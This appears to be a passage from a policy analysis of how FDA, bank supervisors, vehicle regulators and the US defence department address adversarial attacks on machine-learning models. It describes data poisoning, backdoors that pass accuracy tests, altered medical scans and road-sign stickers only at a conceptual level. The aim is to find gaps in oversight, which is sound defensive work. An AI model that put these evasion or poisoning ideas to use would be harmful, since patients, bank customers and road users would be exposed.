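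The FDA also wants manufacturers to explain how they manage the loss of accuracy that adversarial training can cause. Suppose a model finds 94% of the tumours in unaltered scans but none in scans that an attacker has altered. After adversarial training, it finds 91% in unaltered scans and 70% in altered ones. Among 1,000 patients with tumours, the retrained model misses 30 more if nobody attacks. It finds more tumours overall only if attackers alter the scans of more than about 41 of those patients, which seems unlikely in most hospitals. Protecting the stored images might save more lives than changing the model.

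Every page of the draft is marked as not for implementation, and its recommendations would remain non-binding even in a final version. The FDA put the final version on the lower-priority "B-list" of its device centre's agenda for the 2026 fiscal year. In April 2026, the centre's director, Michelle Tarver, told MedTech Dive that the agency was still reviewing comments.

In *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*, the law firm Hogan Lovells reports that there has already been a "dramatic increase" in the FDA's security questions about AI devices, including questions about poisoned data. Some concern products that never connect to the internet and have only a USB port. The firm gives no figures and sells advice on the subject, but its account is plausible because a manufacturer that wants approval has a strong reason to answer. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug,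 and Cosmetic Act also gives the agency a stronger legal basis for questions about devices that can connect to the internet, because it requires their manufacturers to plan for vulnerabilities found after sale.

A draft can therefore influence a product more than a finished voluntary standard does. But the draft sets no minimum level of resistance to attack, so a manufacturer can't tell in advance which answer will satisfy the reviewer.

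Manufacturers must monitor their devices after sale and report deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions. The draft describes a fuller plan for monitoring changes in patients, input data and accuracy. The FDA generally doesn't require such a plan for devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which is for products similar to ones already on the market. For devices that need full premarket approval, it can make the plan a condition of approval.

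### Approving changes before anyone makes them

A manufacturer that retrains a medical model may need the FDA's permission to release the new version. To avoid applying again each time, it can include a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) with its original application. King & Spalding's *FDA Releases Draft Guidance on Submission Recommendations for AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025) notes that the January draft encourages manufacturers to consider such plans. The FDA issued separate guidance on them in December 2024, and *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) dates the final version to 18 August 2025.

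In a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, explains how it will make and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks. If the agency authorises the plan with the device, the manufacturer can later release any change that follows the plan without a new application. A change outside the plan may need one.

Suppose the tumour program's plan allows retraining on new scans by the same method, as long as the new version still finds at least 92% of tumours in a fixed set of test scans. The manufacturer then discovers that somebody poisoned part of the training data. It removes the poisoned scans and retrains the model, which now finds 93% of the test tumours. If the plan covers removing data, the repaired version can reach patients within days.

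If the manufacturer instead has to defend against altered scans, adversarial training brings the result down to 91%. That fails the plan's test, and the training method is new. The agency doesn't usually ask for a new 510(k) application when a software change only strengthens security, but this change also affects diagnoses. The manufacturer would probably have to apply again, and the vulnerable version would remain in use in the meantime unless the manufacturer withdrew the product.

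A plan can also help an attacker. If it lets the manufacturer retrain every month on scans from participating hospitals, poisoned scans can reach the model through an approved process. The accuracy test won't reveal a backdoor. A good plan would therefore include tests against named attacks, a way to return to an earlier version and an emergency change that lowers accuracy somewhat. The manufacturer has to think of these before the first sale.

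The EU's AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that keep learning. A change doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider specified it in advance and it was part of the original assessment. This reduces the uncertainty about retraining, but only for providers that predicted what they would need to change.

### Banks and the older idea of model risk

A bank can usually start using a fraud detector without asking a regulator first. Supervisors examine how the bank manages its models, and their expectations predate most research on adversarial attacks. American practice grew out of guidance issued in April 2011 by the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks. The guidance asked banks to treat wrong or misused models as a distinct risk and to have each model challenged by competent people who hadn't built it.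 This applied to purchased models too, so a bank using a payment processor's detector couldn't simply trust the processor.

The 2011 guidance doesn't discuss attackers, but it asks for sensitivity analysis, in which the bank changes a model's inputs slightly and checks whether the output moves more than expected. This is close to a test for evasion, except that nobody searches for the worst change. A reviewer could follow the guidance carefully and still record the detector with 1,000 features as stable, because only a chosen combination of small changes changes its score by much.

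In a March 2024 report on AI and cybersecurity in finance, the US Treasury named data poisoning, data leakage, evasion and model extraction as threats, but the report created no duties. In October 2024, New York's financial regulator sent the firms it supervises a letter, mostly about criminals who use AI, for example to imitate an executive's voice. The letter added nothing to the state's existing cybersecurity requirements.

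The Monetary Authority of Singapore, which supervises banks, insurers and payment firms, published a paper on generative AI in July 2024 that covers leaked data, manipulated models and deepfakes. A second paper, from December 2024, describes how banks the authority had reviewed manage the risks of their AI models. Neither paper is binding. In November 2025, the authority proposed guidelines on AI risk for all financial institutions. Under these, each institution would keep an inventory of its AI uses, rate how much each one matters and apply controls throughout a model's life.

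Singapore's approach is more promising than that of the United States, because the same supervisor can check whether a model is accurate and whether somebody could manipulate it. In the United States, the clearest list of attacks came from a department that doesn't examine banks' models. Neither country has told banks what rate of successful attacks is acceptable.

Reporting rules are stricter, but their deadlines apply to serious disruptions. American banks must notify their regulator within 36 hours of determining that a computer-security incident has seriously disrupted their business or is likely to. Banks in Singapore have one hour from discovering a severe incident. If a thief gets forty stolen-card payments past the fraud filter, every system keeps running, so neither deadline applies. A bank may have to report large thefts as suspected crimes, but that report describes the money and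 the suspect and needn't explain how the model was deceived.

### A sticker on a road sign

UN Regulation No. 155 covers the cybersecurity of vehicles in the countries that apply it, including Japan and the members of the EU. The United States doesn't apply it, and manufacturers there certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards. Under the regulation, a manufacturer first needs a certificate, valid for up to three years, for its security management, and then an approval for each type of vehicle. The authority must refuse that approval if, for example, the manufacturer hasn't done a thorough risk assessment. After sale, the manufacturer must look for new attacks and report its findings to the authority at least once a year.

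A sticker on a stop sign may not count as one of these attacks. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protecting vehicles and their functions from "cyber threats to electrical or electronic components". A sticker doesn't touch any component, and the camera works and the software runs as written, but the model misclassifies the sign. An annex lists threats that every manufacturer must consider, and most of them involve servers, communications, software updates, plugs and stored data. The closest entry is interference with short-range wireless systems or sensors, but it is listed under attacks through a vehicle's external connections.

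There is also a good argument that the sticker counts. The regulation protects a vehicle's functions, including sign reading. It defines a threat broadly, as a potential cause of an unwanted incident that may harm a system, an organisation or a person. Manufacturers must also consider "any other relevant risk" beyond the annex. An approval authority could cite those words to demand a test with altered signs. But a manufacturer that left stickers out could make a respectable case from the definition and the list.

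The international standards divide the problem awkwardly. ISO/SAE 21434, on cybersecurity engineering, covers what could happen if an attacker compromised part of a vehicle's electronics, but the road sign belongs to the highway authority and isn't part of the vehicle. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough, such as a camera that can't read a muddy sign, and it excludes cybersecurity threats. ISO/PAS 8800 is a 2024 safety specification for AI in vehicles that covers wrong outputs from a model.

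ISO 21448 therefore clearly covers mud, but a sticker with exactly the same effect may not clearly fall under any standard. Engineers could treat both as perception faults, which would be better than waiting for the standards bodies to settle the question. They would still need to search for harmful patterns, because an attacker chooses where to put the sticker, whereas mud falls at random.

If the manufacturer retrains the sign reader afterwards, UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates applies. The manufacturer has to assess whether the update affects anything the authority approved and, if so, get the approval extended. This leaves more to later review than the American medical plans do. Article 15 of the AI Act doesn't apply directly to cars, since the Act leaves its requirements for them to future EU vehicle rules.

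### What Congress asked of the Pentagon

American defence law has the broadest list of attacks, and Defense Department officials can refuse to let a system operate. The defence authorisation act for the 2026 fiscal year, which became law on 18 December 2025, contains two relevant provisions. The first, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025), gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until 16 June 2026, to put a department-wide AI security policy into effect. The policy must cover tampering with models, data leakage, prompt injection, model extraction, jailbreaks, supply-chain attacks and "model serialization attacks", in which commands hidden in a saved model file run when someone opens it.

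The list doesn't mention evasion or data poisoning by name. It isn't exhaustive, and poisoning could count as a supply-chain attack, but the omission of evasion is surprising in a military law. An enemy could paint a pattern on a lorry to confuse a drone's camera without tampering with the model or typing a prompt.

The department's own guide to managing cybersecurity risk in AI systems, issued five months before the act, is more complete on this point (DoD, 2025). It lists evasion and membership inference as threats to the infrastructure used to develop models, although evasion mostly happens once a model is in use. The guide relies heavily on MITRE ATLAS and lets system owners choose which of its safeguards suit them. An official can still refuse to authorise a system with serious unresolved findings, or accept the risk in writing. Many of those findings come from scans for known software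 vulnerabilities, which wouldn't reveal that a painted pattern can fool a model.

The second provision, U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Secretary to create a security framework for contractors that develop, deploy, store or host AI for the department, and to make it binding through procurement rules. The framework must cover data poisoning, tampering, theft, monitoring and incident reporting. Its strictest requirements, for the most capable systems, should give protection similar to that of national security systems. Congress also told the department to weigh the security benefits against slower AI development.

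Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) calls the provision an "important first". The provision sets a deadline of 16 June 2026 for a progress report to Congress, but none for the framework itself.

The basis for that framework has since become less certain. The U.S. Congress wants the department to build, as far as feasible, on existing programmes, including the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which checks contractors' security. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports that in July the department suspended the programme's second phase, which would have brought in outside assessors. For now, contractors mostly assess themselves against an older NIST standard, and the government checks a selection.

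Kirsten Davies, the department's chief information officer, said that more than half of over 1,100 responses favoured the pause and some reform, and that the programme had been too hard on smaller companies. She also objected to checks that capture a single moment. Her objection is strong for learned models, which may change every month, but self-assessment doesn't solve the problem, because a contractor that never looks for altered inputs can honestly report that it has found none.

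The department also had to give Congress a review of its AI security practices by 31 August. *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, a commentary in the Washington Examiner, described the report as still due three weeks before that date. The act doesn't require the report or the policy to be public, so outsiders can't easily judge how far the department has complied.

Congress is considering further defence measures. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print*, a subcommittee draft for the next authorisation act, includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Department of Defense (DOD). The law firm Wiley Rein says in *New AI Incident Reporting Framework Proposed for DOD* (2026) that the proposal protects people who make disclosures but leaves other details vague. Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*,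 describes a separate bill from October that would add reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

### One altered input in three industries

An attacker can make a model give a confident wrong answer by slightly changing its input, without altering its weights. Someone with access to a hospital's image store could alter a scan so that the program misses a tumour. A thief could adjust the details of a stolen-card payment sent to a payment processor, and somebody could put a sticker on a stop sign to mislead a vehicle.

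| | Medical scanner | Payment filter | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must foresee it | The manufacturer; the FDA's draft names evasion | The bank, as part of model risk; the 2011 guidance names no attackers | The manufacturer, if the authority considers it a relevant risk |
| Who must test for it | The manufacturer, though the minimum tests may miss it | Reviewers who didn't build the model, using sensitivity analysis | The manufacturer, if its risk assessment includes it |
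| Who must report it | The manufacturer, after a death, serious injury or malfunction | The bank, if it seriously disrupts business; large thefts separately, as crimes | The manufacturer, at least yearly, if it counts as a cyberattack |
| Who can stop the product | The FDA, before or after sale | Nobody in advance; supervisors can object later | The approval authority, before or after sale |

The scanner is the easiest of the three to protect by conventional means. If it digitally signs each image it takes, the program can reject any image altered afterwards. Signatures can't protect the payment filter, because the thief writes the payment, or the car, because it has no original road sign to compare with the altered one.

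An attack is also hardest to notice in a hospital. A cardholder usually complains within weeks, and after a car crash the sticker that caused it may still be in plain view. A patient whose tumour the program missed may not find out for a year, and the doctors will probably assume that the program made an ordinary mistake. The manufacturer has a duty to report malfunctions, but this doesn't expose the attack if nobody compares the altered scan with the original. Even if the manufacturer reports the missed tumour, the regulator may not learn that somebody caused the error deliberately.

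None of these rules clearly requires anyone to report an altered input that deceived a model but did no serious harm. A researcher who is the first to discover such an input has the most reliable way to report it in medicine, because manufacturers of internet-capable medical devices must have a procedure for receiving and disclosing vulnerabilities. To report the sticker, a researcher may first have to persuade the carmaker that it is a cybersecurity problem.
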